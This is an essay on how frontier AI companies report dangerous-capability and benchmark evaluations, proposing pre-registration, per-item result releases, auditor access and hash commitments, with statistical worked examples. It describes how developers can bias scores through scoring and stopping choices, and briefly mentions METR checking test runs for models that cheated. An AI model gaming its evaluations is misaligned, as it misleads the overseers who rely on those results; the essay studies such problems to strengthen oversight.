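Outside attention has sometimes made companies disclose more. When the index team asked companies for reports in 2024, they revealed previously private information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Those companies had agreed to take part and had a chance to improve their position in a public ranking. A company that expects outsiders to use its figures as evidence of misreporting may respond differently.

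Companies publish more about their models' abilities than about their risks, which is the best sign that they avoid embarrassing disclosures. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability evaluations, but only four published risk evaluations at launch. Both kinds take staff time and can reveal proprietary methods, so neither concern easily explains the difference. One person interviewed by Reuel and colleagues said that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad" on environmental impact. Another said that their company played down its work on bias because of the political climate.

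This is evidence that companies worry about their reputation, but not specifically that they fear forensic tests. Outsiders can test a model for bias themselves, but they usually can't measure the energy used to train it unless the company provides data. If companies were mainly trying to avoid independent re-runs, their reporting on bias should have declined more than their reporting on energy. It declined less over the three years to the third quarter of 2025.

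Test saturation better explains much of what Anthropic did. A test on which every new model gets nearly full marks can't show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and Anthropic left some biology tests out of its February card for this reason. But a rule-out test saturates just when it stops producing the result the company wants, so an honest company and an evasive one would both drop it then.

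A company has no reason to hide a nearly perfect score on a benchmark it advertises, so advertised benchmarks help to distinguish between these explanations. Anthropic's February card has sections on GPQA Diamond and on AIME, a mathematics competition, but its July card has neither. The company seems to drop saturated tests even when the scores are flattering. That supports its explanation for the biology tests, but not its explanation for basing a verdict on 16 people's opinions when it could have built harder tests.

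A company may withhold questions, transcripts and methods because they contain dangerous information. That is a weaker reason to withhold an overall score, which wouldn't help anyone make a weapon, though an attacker could use it to choose a model. Nuclear risk is the clearest case of such secrecy. The US government's nuclear security agency tests Anthropic's models but gives even the company only high-level results, and Anthropic publishes none of them. If danger is the reason, the secrecy should be equally strict whether the results are good or bad. Danger also can't explain less detailed reporting on bias or energy use.

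If companies report less precisely mainly to protect trade secrets, they should be most secretive about how they build their models, and they are. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for information about data, computing power and other inputs. If the main reason is cost, it should affect expensive tests and small companies most. Anthropic did drop its human trials for Opus 5 and keep the automated tests. But Writer, a much smaller company than Amazon, scored 72 on the index to Amazon's 39, so a company with modest resources can disclose a lot if it wants to.

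The timing isn't clear evidence that scrutiny was the cause either. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, before California passed SB 53. According to hugobowne's summary in *Section 2*, the safety policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 put less weight on yes-or-no thresholds. SB 53 had taken effect a month earlier, but Opus 4.6 also reached most of the old thresholds that February.

A before-and-after comparison of the industry would need many more reports. Of the 28 that Free Systems lists, only four date from before 2026, and all four are OpenAI's. If about half the reports gave numerical thresholds, the difference in that share between the 4 early reports and the 24 later ones would have a standard error of 27 percentage points. The smallest detectable change would be about 76 points. Even a change that large would be hard to attribute to the law, because OpenAI may report differently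 from the other companies.

A more informative study would follow individual tests after an outsider re-runs them and publishes less favorable results. If scrutiny makes reporting less precise, the company should become vaguer about that test in its next report, but not about equally saturated tests that nobody has re-run. Other companies that use the same test but were not criticized would provide a second comparison. Google's decision to recalculate its RE-Bench score using METR's method would count against the hypothesis, though a single case is weak evidence.

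### Required fields and the treatment of omissions

SB 53 lets large developers decide most of what goes into their risk summaries. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that five leading companies had published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but these still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds. A company can meet a general duty to explain itself by writing more without being more precise.

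A required field is harder to satisfy that way because, for each named test, a company would have to give a score, state that it did not run the test, or state that it ran the test and is withholding the result. In the example with ten companies, this would remove the advantage of staying silent. Readers could tell the companies with scores of 70 and 90 apart from the five that had not tested, and the company with 70 would publish again. The company with 90 could still withhold its score, but readers would know what that meant. To hide that it had run the test, it would have to lie, which is far riskier than saying nothing.

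Fixed formats also make it harder to leave out the context needed to interpret a number. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard structure with six features for describing who carried out an AI audit and how, and STREAM does something similar for chemical and biological tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* found that each report it examined had useful details that the others lacked, so companies could start by copying one another.

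Under either remedy, a company could still fill the field with the result of a weak attempt, or of a test that outsiders can't repeat. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, partly because those results depended on internal software and large computing budgets. But a precise number at least gives outsiders a figure to compare with their own result if they can re-run the test.

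Regulators could go further and presume that a model had crossed the threshold if the company omitted the result, unless the company showed otherwise. In the example, they would assume a score of 90 for every company that did not report one. Every company with a better score would then have a reason to publish it, and those that had not tested would have a reason to start. Where a result is too dangerous to publish, the company could give the exact score to a government tester and publish only the verdict. The government could then run the forensic test that outsiders no longer could.

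This presumption would be harsh on small developers that can't afford the tests. It could also reduce precision, because a company that accepts the safeguards no longer needs to know exactly how capable its model is. Anthropic's July card says that once the necessary safeguards are in place, it matters less whether a model has crossed a threshold, and "we may discuss that question in less detail". That is reasonable for a single launch, but it leaves outsiders with a poorer record for judging later models. A regulator would do better to require the score even from companies that accept the presumption.

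Required tests will also go out of date. The index had to replace more than half of its indicators after two editions, so it can no longer show clearly whether transparency fell. Regulators could preserve some comparability by requiring companies that change a test to run both the old and new versions on at least one model, as Anthropic did with its virology test.

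## Clinical trial registration and thresholds fixed in advance

Making companies publish a score does little good if they can choose how to calculate it after seeing the results. Medical researchers had the same freedom, because a clinical trial usually measures many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure. The remedy was pre-registration, in which researchers record their chosen outcomes, thresholds and analysis plan before they know the results. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public registry, opened in 2000.

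### Heart trials before and after 2000

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). They recalculated each trial's effect on its primary outcome, the main result it was designed to measure, and counted a benefit only if it was statistically significant. They found a benefit in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) but in only 2 of the 25 published later (8%). Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

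The paper's trial-by-trial list matches these totals, and the difference is too large to be chance (p = 0.0005).

Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit for a heart-related outcome other than their main one. If the researchers had been able to present that outcome as the main one, between 12 and 14 of the 25 trials (48–56%) could have reported a success, close to the share before 2000. This is the best evidence in the study that registration mattered, but it doesn't show that the earlier researchers had chosen their outcomes that way.

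### What else changed

Registration and publication date coincide exactly in this sample, so nobody can compare registered and unregistered trials from the same period. Anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the fall. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, which left new treatments less room to help. The NHLBI took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out a switch from placebos to effective drugs as the comparison, because about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods. They accept that their design can't show what caused the fall.

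The outcomes that trials measured also changed. Sixteen of the earlier trials measured intermediate signs such as weight, blood pressure or the narrowing of arteries, compared with four of the later ones. Lowering someone's blood pressure is easier than preventing a death, so this change may explain part of the fall in successes. It can't explain all of it, because the share of successes also fell among trials that measured illness or death, from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

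The timing also complicates the case for registration. Eighteen of the 25 later trials were first funded before the registry opened in 2000. Their researchers may still have registered them before seeing any results, which would have stopped them from picking the best outcome, but Kaplan and Irvin recorded only whether registration came before publication.

Success rates can also change without any new rule. In *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology*, the share of fertility trials with no significant result rose from 60% in 2010–2015 to 75% in 2021–2025, long after leading journals began requiring registration. The sample has only 35 trials, five of them from the first period, and the trials also became much larger. A more convincing study of registration would compare journals or funders that began requiring it at different times.

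### Outcomes that changed without notice

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked whether researchers kept to their registered plans. In late 2015, the team took all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. For each trial, they checked the published paper for the outcomes set before the trial began, which they took from the protocol if it was public and from the registry entry if not. If the researchers had changed an outcome and disclosed the change, the team counted it as correctly reported.

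Even by that standard, 58 of the 67 trials (87%) needed a correction. The papers correctly reported 76% of primary outcomes and 55% of secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes, about five per trial, without disclosing that these were new.

This is called outcome switching, and it makes chance findings easy to publish. The average trial had registered about 14 outcomes. A useless drug tested on 14 independent outcomes has a 51% chance of showing a significant difference, good or bad, on at least one of them. Goldacre and colleagues did not try to judge the researchers' motives, but they cite an earlier review which found that switching favoured significant results in half the trials where researchers had checked for this.

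The team sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of them. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* published all seven letters they received online. *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average delay of 150 days. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 they received. The editors of *Annals* wrote that pre-specification was "not an altar at which to worship". The *New England Journal*'s editors replied that interested readers could compare the documents themselves. This comparison had taken the team between one and seven hours per trial.

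Registration works mostly, but not only, when someone compares the plan with the report. Papers in the *New England Journal* correctly reported 96% of their registered primary outcomes, even though its editors left the comparison to readers. But they correctly reported only 47% of the secondary ones, so a plan that nobody checks seems to protect the main result much better than the rest.

Checking a paper against its registration is also far easier than any forensic test. A reader can spot a missing outcome in a single trial, without statistics or a large sample. The team reported 756 discrepancies and later learned that two were mistakes, an error rate of 0.3%. A study of a single six-week period can't show whether such checks improve later papers.

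### The same results, safe or unsafe

An AI company has at least as much freedom as a medical researcher. Suppose it gives a model ten laboratory-planning tasks, with five attempts at each. The model solves one task five times, one four times, one three times and three just once, and never solves the other four. That makes 15 successes in 50 attempts. The company considers the model unsafe to release without extra safeguards if its score reaches a threshold.

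| Scoring rule | Score | Verdict with a 50% threshold | Verdict with a 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts that succeed | 30% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Share of tasks solved at least once | 60% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Share of tasks solved in most attempts | 30% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Share of tasks solved in every attempt | 10% | Safe | Safe |

Every score in the table is correct, and a company could find a reason for each rule. If it chooses the rule after seeing the results, it can reach whichever verdict it prefers, and so can a critic who wants to embarrass it. An independent re-run with the company's rule would confirm its score. Google's recalculated RE-Bench score shows that the choice of rule can matter this much in practice.

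A company can also influence its results by choosing when to stop testing. A model with a true success rate of 50% has about a 13% chance of scoring below 40% on a run of 20 questions. If the testers can do up to three runs with fresh questions and report the first score below 40%, the chance of getting such a score rises to about 35%.

### What the plan has to fix

A plan that fixes only the threshold leaves most of these choices open. To close them, the company would have to settle at least seven things before testing.

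| What to fix | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | 100 listed questions and a rule for removing faulty ones | Dropping questions the model got right |
| Number of attempts | Five per question | Allowing fewer attempts to keep the score low |
| Elicitation effort | At least 200 staff hours, with tools, on a version without refusal training | Giving up while the score is still low |
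| Scoring | A question counts as solved if any attempt succeeds | Switching to the average |
| Threshold | 50% | Moving the threshold above the score |
| Stopping rule | One full run, repeated only after a documented fault | Repeating the test until the score falls |
| Action | Stronger safeguards before release | Crossing the threshold and launching anyway |

The last row is easy to forget, but the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about whether a High rating for cyber risk was enough on its own to require the safeguards.

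For dangerous capabilities, the plan should set a minimum amount of testing and no maximum. If an engineer later finds a prompt that doubles the score, the company should act on the higher score, even if the plan doesn't mention such prompts. The plan is meant to stop the company from replacing a planned alarming result with an unplanned reassuring one. For advertised benchmarks, the plan should set a maximum number of attempts, because extra attempts would help the company.

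### Proposals for AI evaluations

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a preregistration template for researchers who study how AI models behave. To show why they need one, Vaccaro simulated experiments on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull later estimates towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other choices, the measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could truthfully report that three models all showed the human-like effect while leaving out the combinations that did not.

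The template covers the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the settings, the grading method and the treatment of refusals. It also includes a question about how many prompts and models the researchers tried beforehand. That question would matter more for AI companies than for drug companies, because nobody can secretly run a trial with thousands of patients, whereas an AI company could run a benchmark one evening and register it the next morning as if it were still planned. A dishonest company could still hide the earlier run, but it would have to make a false statement that an employee could expose.

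Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a fuller protocol with six phases in *PREP-Eval*. Evaluators set their goals, design the tests and write a project plan, which they register before collecting data. After the analysis they file a final report that explains every departure from the plan. The registration can be private, which would suit tests whose details might help someone build a weapon. Carro and colleagues criticise recent system cards from leading developers for giving little information about why the developers chose their benchmarks and whether they ran others without reporting them.

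They apply the protocol to six examples, but five are existing studies and the sixth is hypothetical, so it is unclear how much the protocol would change what evaluators report. They also concede that it may not cover everything a large company does to test a frontier model, and that it is poorly suited to very short timelines. The second limitation is serious when outside testers may get only a few days with a model.

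The UK government's AI Security Institute avoids part of this problem by planning its tests in advance. The institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) explains that staff document, review and approve their experiments, and even draft the report, before they start setting up the model. The institute calls this preregistration. The plans cover methods, scoring, elicitation guidelines and expected headline claims, but not the final prompts and settings, which staff have to adapt to each model. To keep this tuning from inflating the scores, staff tune on one set of tasks and test on another.

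This is the clearest use of pre-registration by a government institute, but the procedure is internal, and the institute adopted it largely to save time and improve quality. Outsiders can't compare the plans with the results unless the institute publishes both. In 2024 the institute also said it eventually aimed to define in advance which results would exceed a capability threshold. CAISI, its US counterpart, fixed its choice of benchmarks before seeing DeepSeek's results, which covers one row of the table.

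No frontier company appears to have published a complete plan of this kind before testing a new model, and the *Evaluation Cards* audit found no links to pre-registrations. Some companies publish numerical thresholds in advance but usually remain free to decide how hard to test, how to score the attempts and what to do about a result near the threshold.

### When models change faster than plans

Companies can reasonably object that a fixed plan soon goes out of date. A new model may get full marks on the chosen test, or better tools may elicit more capability than the planned method would. The threshold may also turn out to be wrong. When Anthropic changed the warning level in its virus-protocol trial, for example, the new level may well have been better.

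Companies should be able to amend a plan if they record the date, the reason and which results the testers had already seen. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, similarly asks evaluators who refine their methods to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. A change made before anyone has seen a score does little harm to a plan's credibility. If a change is made later, the company should give the verdict under both the old and the new rule. Goldacre and colleagues followed the same principle in their own study by disclosing that they had added two outcomes at the end.

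Testers can also plan for some changes. Vaccaro's template lets researchers register a rule such as switching to harder questions if a pilot shows accuracy above 90%. An AI company could likewise name in advance the harder test it will use if a model scores too high on the first one. Such a rule would have given Anthropic something firmer than a staff survey to rely on when assessing Claude Opus 4.6.

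A plan can cover models that don't exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) first tested 14 models and then, on March 25, 2026, registered its datasets, 11 configurations, exclusion rules, thresholds and a rule for deciding which future models would count. It later ran the plan on the six eligible models that companies released after that date, so nobody could have tried the analysis on them beforehand.

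A developer can't offer the same assurance so easily, because it has its model before anyone else and tests it throughout training. It could register its test plan before training starts, or let someone else hold the test questions. Defense One (2026) describes a voluntary US government programme that takes the second approach, in which the standards agency NIST supplies unseen test data, common metrics and scoring. The first tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the programme doesn't yet cover the dangers that most company thresholds address.

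Amendments could become a loophole if a company rewrote its plan just before every launch. But each amendment would leave a dated record, and readers would notice if nearly all of them made it easier to release a model.

Somebody would have to do that reading. At COMPare's pace of one to seven hours per report, checking the 28 model reports that Free Systems lists would take 28 to 196 hours. Long system cards would take longer, but a small watchdog group could still do it. Getting a company to respond would be harder, since even medical journals rejected most of COMPare's letters. SB 53 might help, because it requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. If a company promised in its framework to follow its registered plans and disclose every change, the Attorney General could compare the plan with the report to show that the company had broken its promise.

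## Publishing results question by question

A registered plan settles how a company will calculate a score, but the company usually publishes only the final average, even if it asked its model 200 questions. If it also published per-item results, meaning the outcome on each question, outsiders who re-ran the test could detect much smaller biases than they can from averages alone.

### What STREAM asks companies to report

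*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, has no criterion for publishing per-item results. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test relates to, how the testers built and graded it, elicitation, the model's scores, human scores for comparison and the company's interpretation. A report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. The score reflects only the quality of the reporting, so a bad test described thoroughly can get full marks.

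Some of STREAM's criteria come close to per-item reporting. Under them, a company should state how many questions the model answered, publish at least one example with a sample answer, and give a summary such as the mean or maximum score, with its uncertainty and the number of runs. STREAM encourages a plot of all the scores but doesn't require one. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the company can give it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's confirmation.

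*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied the standard to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It counts alternatives, such as human and automated grading, as one criterion, for a total of 23. At least one report at least partly met 16 of these, but the reporting on individual tests met fewer. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology test and 8 of 22 for another, and Google's met no more than 5 of 19 for any test. None of the three reports printed an example question, described its elicitation in full or stated concretely which results would have changed the company's conclusion.

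One of its examples shows how an average score can hide a difference between models. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the nonprofit that designed the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required picking every correct answer, where o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. If per-item results on the easier version had shown both models failing the same questions, readers could have suspected that the test had reached its ceiling.

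Those models are long out of date, and some newer reports are more detailed. Anthropic's July 2026 card plots most of the individual runs on its RNA design test. OpenAI's August 2026 update on GPT-5.6 breaks down results on disallowed content by category and notes which differences from an earlier model are statistically significant. But category averages don't show results on individual items, and no frontier company appears to publish per-item results for its dangerous capability tests. Public reporting in general often lacks much more basic information. *Evaluation Cards* found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric in its collection lacked at least one of the settings needed to repeat the test.

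### Records of each question and each run

Companies could use an existing format. Every Eval Ever, the database that Batzner and colleagues built, stores each test run as a summary file that records the model, the settings, the score and whether the developer or an outsider ran the test. An optional second file has one line per question, with the prompt, the model's answer, the correct answer and the score. If the model uses tools, this file can also include every action the model took. Nobody can alter a record once the project has accepted it, so a company that found a mistake would have to add a visible correction.

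Large collections of question-by-question results already exist. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) presents OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long a software task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, and links to the analysis code and the raw data on individual runs. METR uses over a hundred tasks and runs each model six times on each. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An average wouldn't show this pattern, because a model with an even chance on every task could have the same average but would be less predictable.

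Other people can reuse this kind of data. *Autonomy frontier tracker*, a personal website, breaks down models' results by type of task and refers to METR's file of individual runs. In *Terminal Bench 2.0*, simonw (2026) loaded 10,947 trial results into a database to compare 27 combinations of model and software on 89 tasks, an average of 4.6 trials for each combination on each task.

METR is an outside evaluator, so its data alone can't reveal bias in a company's self-assessment. If a company published its own runs on the same tasks, outsiders could compare them with METR's.

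### The same two scores, with and without item records

Suppose a company reports that its model passed 60% of the 200 questions in a dangerous capability test, and an independent re-run finds 66%. With only the two averages, an outsider would usually treat them as independent and calculate the standard error of the gap as:

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 200 + 0.66 × 0.34 / 200) = 0.048

Dividing the gap by its standard error gives z = 0.06 / 0.048 = 1.2. The test flags a company only if z exceeds 1.96, so this one passes.

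Now suppose that both sides publish their per-item results:

| | Passed in the re-run | Failed in the re-run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed in the company's run | 112 | 8 | 120 |
| Failed in the company's run | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 132 | 68 | 200 |

The two runs agree on 172 questions, which therefore reveal nothing about which run did better. If the runs were equally good, each of the other 28 questions would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar proposed in 1947, checks whether the split is too uneven for that:

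z = (20 − 8) / √(20 + 8) = 12 / 5.29 = 2.3

The outsider can now flag the company, although neither score has changed. The probability of a split at least this uneven, calculated exactly, is 3.6%.

The averages alone can't settle the matter, because very different question-by-question results could produce them. If the re-run had passed every question the company's run passed, plus 12 more, z would be 3.5. If the two runs had disagreed on 148 questions, the most these averages allow, z would be 1.0.

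If the true bias is 6 points and the runs typically disagree on 28 questions, the paired test detects the bias about 62% of the time. The test on averages detects it only about 9% of the time because, like Epoch AI's GPQA check, it includes noise from the choice of questions. Using the paired test lowers the smallest detectable bias from nearly 12 points to 7.4.

The gain is larger if the two runs rarely disagree by chance. When Batzner and colleagues re-ran WikiFact, a test of factual recall, about 92% of the item scores matched the official ones, and they considered the mismatches consistent with randomness in the models' answers. At that rate, two unbiased runs of 200 questions would disagree on about 16, and the smallest detectable bias would be 2.8 × √16 / 200 = 5.6 percentage points. Several attempts at each question would lower this threshold further.

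Question-by-question results can't make up for a very short test. Even if every disagreement favours the re-run, the outsider needs at least six of them, because five would all go the same way by chance one time in 16. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic has used a set of 23 private hacking challenges. A re-run would have to beat the company's score by at least six challenges, or 26 points, before a paired test with one attempt per challenge could flag the difference.

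Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* similarly warns that if one model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 87, there may be no statistical reason to prefer the second. The argument relies on overlapping confidence intervals and does not account for the models answering the same questions, but the conclusion holds. Even if the second model got everything right that the first did, plus four more, chance alone would produce a split that uneven one time in eight.

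McNemar's test also assumes that the questions are independent. If ten of them concern the same laboratory scenario, one misunderstanding could change all ten answers, and the test would overstate the evidence. Even if the questions were independent, a consistent difference in set-up between the two evaluations would look like bias.

### Other checks that become possible

If the records include every attempt, outsiders can recalculate the score under any scoring rule. With such records, they could have applied METR's method to Google's first RE-Bench result instead of waiting for Google to do it.

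Outsiders can also look for missing questions. Suppose the company in the example had dropped ten questions and reported 114 passes out of 190, which is also 60%. The model's score on the full test would be between 57% and 62%, depending on how it did on those ten. If the model passes 132 of the 200 questions in the re-run, including all ten that the company dropped, the outsider has good reason to ask why they were dropped. If the ten had been chosen at random, there would be only a 1.4% chance that all of them were among the passes. The company might answer that the questions were faulty, but a model is more likely to fail a question with a wrong answer key than to pass it.

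A model that does well on hard questions should rarely fail easy ones. Outsiders can check this if they know how hard each question is, which they can estimate from other models' results. NIST, the US standards agency, has published a statistical method for making such estimates and tried it on 22 models and three benchmarks. Suppose a test has 50 questions that comparable models pass 95% of the time. An equally capable model would fail two or three of them on average. If failures are independent, it would fail ten or more only about once in 6,000 tests.

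Ten such failures could mean that someone altered the results, but a refusal, a broken tool or an answer in the wrong format could also cause them. The cause would often be clear from the model's answers, as it was from Pythia's empty ones when Batzner and colleagues compared the records.

A company can report a score accurately and still mislead readers about what its model can do, because the test itself may be flawed. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* examined 1,000 questions meant to measure simple deduction, such as which animal a wolf called Emily fears, given that wolves fear mice. The questions fell into three clusters that largely matched their correct answers. In one cluster every correct answer was "sheep", and in another almost every one was "wolf". The models' scores therefore depended partly on which animals they tended to name.

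### What the records leave out

Item records don't show how hard the company tried to draw out the model's abilities. If its testers gave the model no tools, the 200 results in the file will be genuine but may understate what the model can do.

A company could also fabricate the records. Changing 12 passes to failures in a file is as easy as changing one average, and the false file will add up correctly. But comparing the file with a re-run could expose the changes. If the company changes passes at random, some of the false failures will be on easy questions, where they stand out. If it changes only passes on hard questions, each failure will look plausible, but together the changes will still widen the gap between the two runs. The company would have the least room to adapt the file to outside results if it committed to its item records before release.

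### Leaked questions and help for attackers

The records can be useful even if the company doesn't publish the questions. It could give each question a random code and publish only the code, the attempt number and "pass" or "fail". For Anthropic's 23 hacking challenges, that would be 23 short lines per attempt, and nobody could learn from them how to break into a computer.

The person re-running the test would need the key that links the codes to the questions. Anyone can have the key for a public benchmark, and the organisation that wrote a private test could hold the key for it. SecureBio has tested OpenAI's models on questions that range from general biology to practical problems involving agents that someone could use as weapons. If a company sent it coded results on the same questions, SecureBio could run the paired test and publish only the two numbers that matter, such as 20 and 8.

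Even coded results might help an attacker choose a model, particularly if the company groups them by topic. Someone who learned that one model passed every question about a particular laboratory step would know which model to ask. The company can reduce this risk by leaving out topic labels, but then outsiders can't check whether the failures cluster in one subject.

Full answers are much riskier to publish. A correct answer to a question about weapons may be dangerous, and a record of successful attempts to get around a model's safeguards would show others how to do it. The Canadian guidance therefore recommends different levels of disclosure for the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and developers, who may need the details to fix the problem.

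| What the company releases | Who could see it | What they could check |
|---|---|---|
| Average score and number of questions | Everyone | Large gaps between two scores |
| Coded pass or fail for each attempt | Everyone, in most cases | Smaller gaps, missing questions, other scoring rules |
| Questions, answers and tool use | Question writers, government institutes | Grading errors, refusals, broken tools |
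| Internal logs, staff and the model itself | Auditors | Elicitation effort, hidden runs, altered records |

On an open-ended test, a person or an automated grader has to decide whether each answer is good enough, and outsiders can't check those decisions if only passes and failures are published. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to compare automated grades with human judgements on a representative sample. For a sensitive test, a trusted body with the full answers could make this comparison and publish how often the automated and human grades agreed.

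METR searches its test runs for signs that the model cheated. Several people then review the suspicious runs and may change the scores, so much can depend on grading. A useful record of such a test would include both the original and revised scores.

### Contamination of future models

Publishing the questions can ruin a test, because companies collect training data from the internet and later models may learn the answers. This is a strong reason to keep the questions private, but not to withhold coded passes and failures, which contain nothing for a model to memorise.

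Some checks require the questions themselves, so evaluators may want to publish part of a test and keep the rest private. If a model does much better on the public part, it may have seen those questions in training. The Canadian guidance adds that evaluators have to withhold a large share of the test, since developers can use the published part to generate similar questions for training.

On a small test, this control would miss all but large effects of contamination. Suppose the evaluator publishes 100 of the 200 questions and a model would score 60% on either half without contamination. The two halves contain different questions, so pairing doesn't help, and the difference between the model's two scores has a standard error of about 7 points. The smallest detectable effect of contamination is about 19 points.

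*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that openness can also reduce contamination. Developers can remove test questions from their training data only if they know what the questions are, and outsiders can use the models' answers to investigate whether they did. This would help with developers who want to avoid contamination but, unlike a private test, it relies on their good faith. The paper does accept held-back questions, access for verified researchers and release after a fixed delay.

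Delaying publication works well for ordinary benchmarks, because disclosure does little harm to a test once leading models answer nearly every question correctly, as they now do on GPQA Diamond. The results would come too late to influence the launch, but a company that expected outsiders to see its answers to each question a year later would still have a reason to report honestly. A delay doesn't solve the problem for weapons tests, because a dangerous laboratory protocol would remain dangerous.

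Governments can avoid publication by holding the questions themselves, as NIST does in the programme that Defense One describes. If a similar programme covered dangerous capabilities, the government could keep a question-by-question record for each model and compare it with the company's own.

### Cost and trade secrets

Releasing item records takes little extra work, because the company has already generated them. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* points out that nobody has to run the model again, so the extra work is mainly converting, checking and uploading the files. Batzner and colleagues provide free converters for three widely used testing programs. Records for 200 questions with five attempts each would fill only 1,000 lines.

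By comparison, METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate one model, and spends much of that time fixing broken runs and reviewing suspicious ones. Others can also avoid repeating that work if the records are published. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the test runs already in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Checking a release for dangerous content would cost more, and somebody has to maintain the shared database for years. These are reasons to start with coded results, which need less review than full answers.

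Trade secrets are a stronger objection to releasing transcripts than to releasing a list of passes and failures. Transcripts can reveal a company's prompts, its software and how its model works through a problem, and the list reveals none of that. The list might show competitors where the model is weak, but once the model is on sale they can usually find that out by testing it themselves.

Companies could reasonably refuse to publish full transcripts, but these objections don't justify withholding coded results on most tests. A company may also fear that critics will search hundreds of outcomes until they find something embarrassing. This could happen, just as researchers can find a chance result among a trial's many outcomes, so critics too should state in advance what they will check.

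### The case for private access

Brundage and colleagues argue that public transparency can't by itself justify trust in frontier companies, because many important details are legitimately confidential and most readers lack the expertise to understand them. Published tests also miss some risks. A company may use a powerful model internally before release, or protect it so badly that someone steals it, and 200 honest test results wouldn't reveal either problem.

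They want auditors to have access to model internals, training processes, records of the company's computing use, governance documents and staff. To protect secrets, a few auditors could examine the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could summarise material that is too sensitive to share. Companies already show confidential information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their systems.

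The first of their four levels of assurance corresponds to the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier companies. They want the leading companies to reach the second level soon. At that level, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's own statements and assess the company as a whole.

This argument about elicitation is convincing. An auditor who can read the testers' messages and see how many hours they spent can judge whether a low score came from a serious attempt, which no reader could determine from a public file.

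But private access replaces trust in the company with trust in the auditor, whom the company may be paying. To address this, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, that staff wait before moving between auditors and AI companies, and that a separate body supervise the auditors. Publication also helps. SecureBio releases its own report alongside the company's when the results are safe to publish, so that nobody takes its findings out of context, and it corrects errors it finds. With coded item records, outsiders could also check part of an auditor's work.

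Auditors could make the public records more trustworthy by comparing them with the company's internal logs. If a company left 5% of its test runs out of the published file, an auditor who picked 59 runs at random from the logs would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that was missing from the file. This works only if the logs are complete, and a company willing to hide runs from the public might also delete them from its logs. Only a fourth-level audit is meant to rule that out.

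## Hash commitments to an evaluation plan

Some evaluation plans are too dangerous to publish before a test, for example because they contain questions about making weapons. But a company that keeps its plan private can rewrite it after seeing the results. A hash commitment, a short published code that fixes the content of a document without revealing it, lets the company prove later that it did not change the plan. This takes almost no effort, but it doesn't prove that the company wrote the plan before it ran the test.

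### Hiding and binding

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 64 characters. The code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, but capitalizing the first letter gives a completely different code, which begins 185f8db3. The same file always gives the same code, but the only known way to recover the file from the code is to guess.

A commitment needs two properties, which *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) calls hiding and binding. Binding means that the company can't later produce a different document with the same code. Finding two documents with the same SHA-256 code by trial and error takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts. A machine making a billion trillion attempts per second would need about ten billion years.

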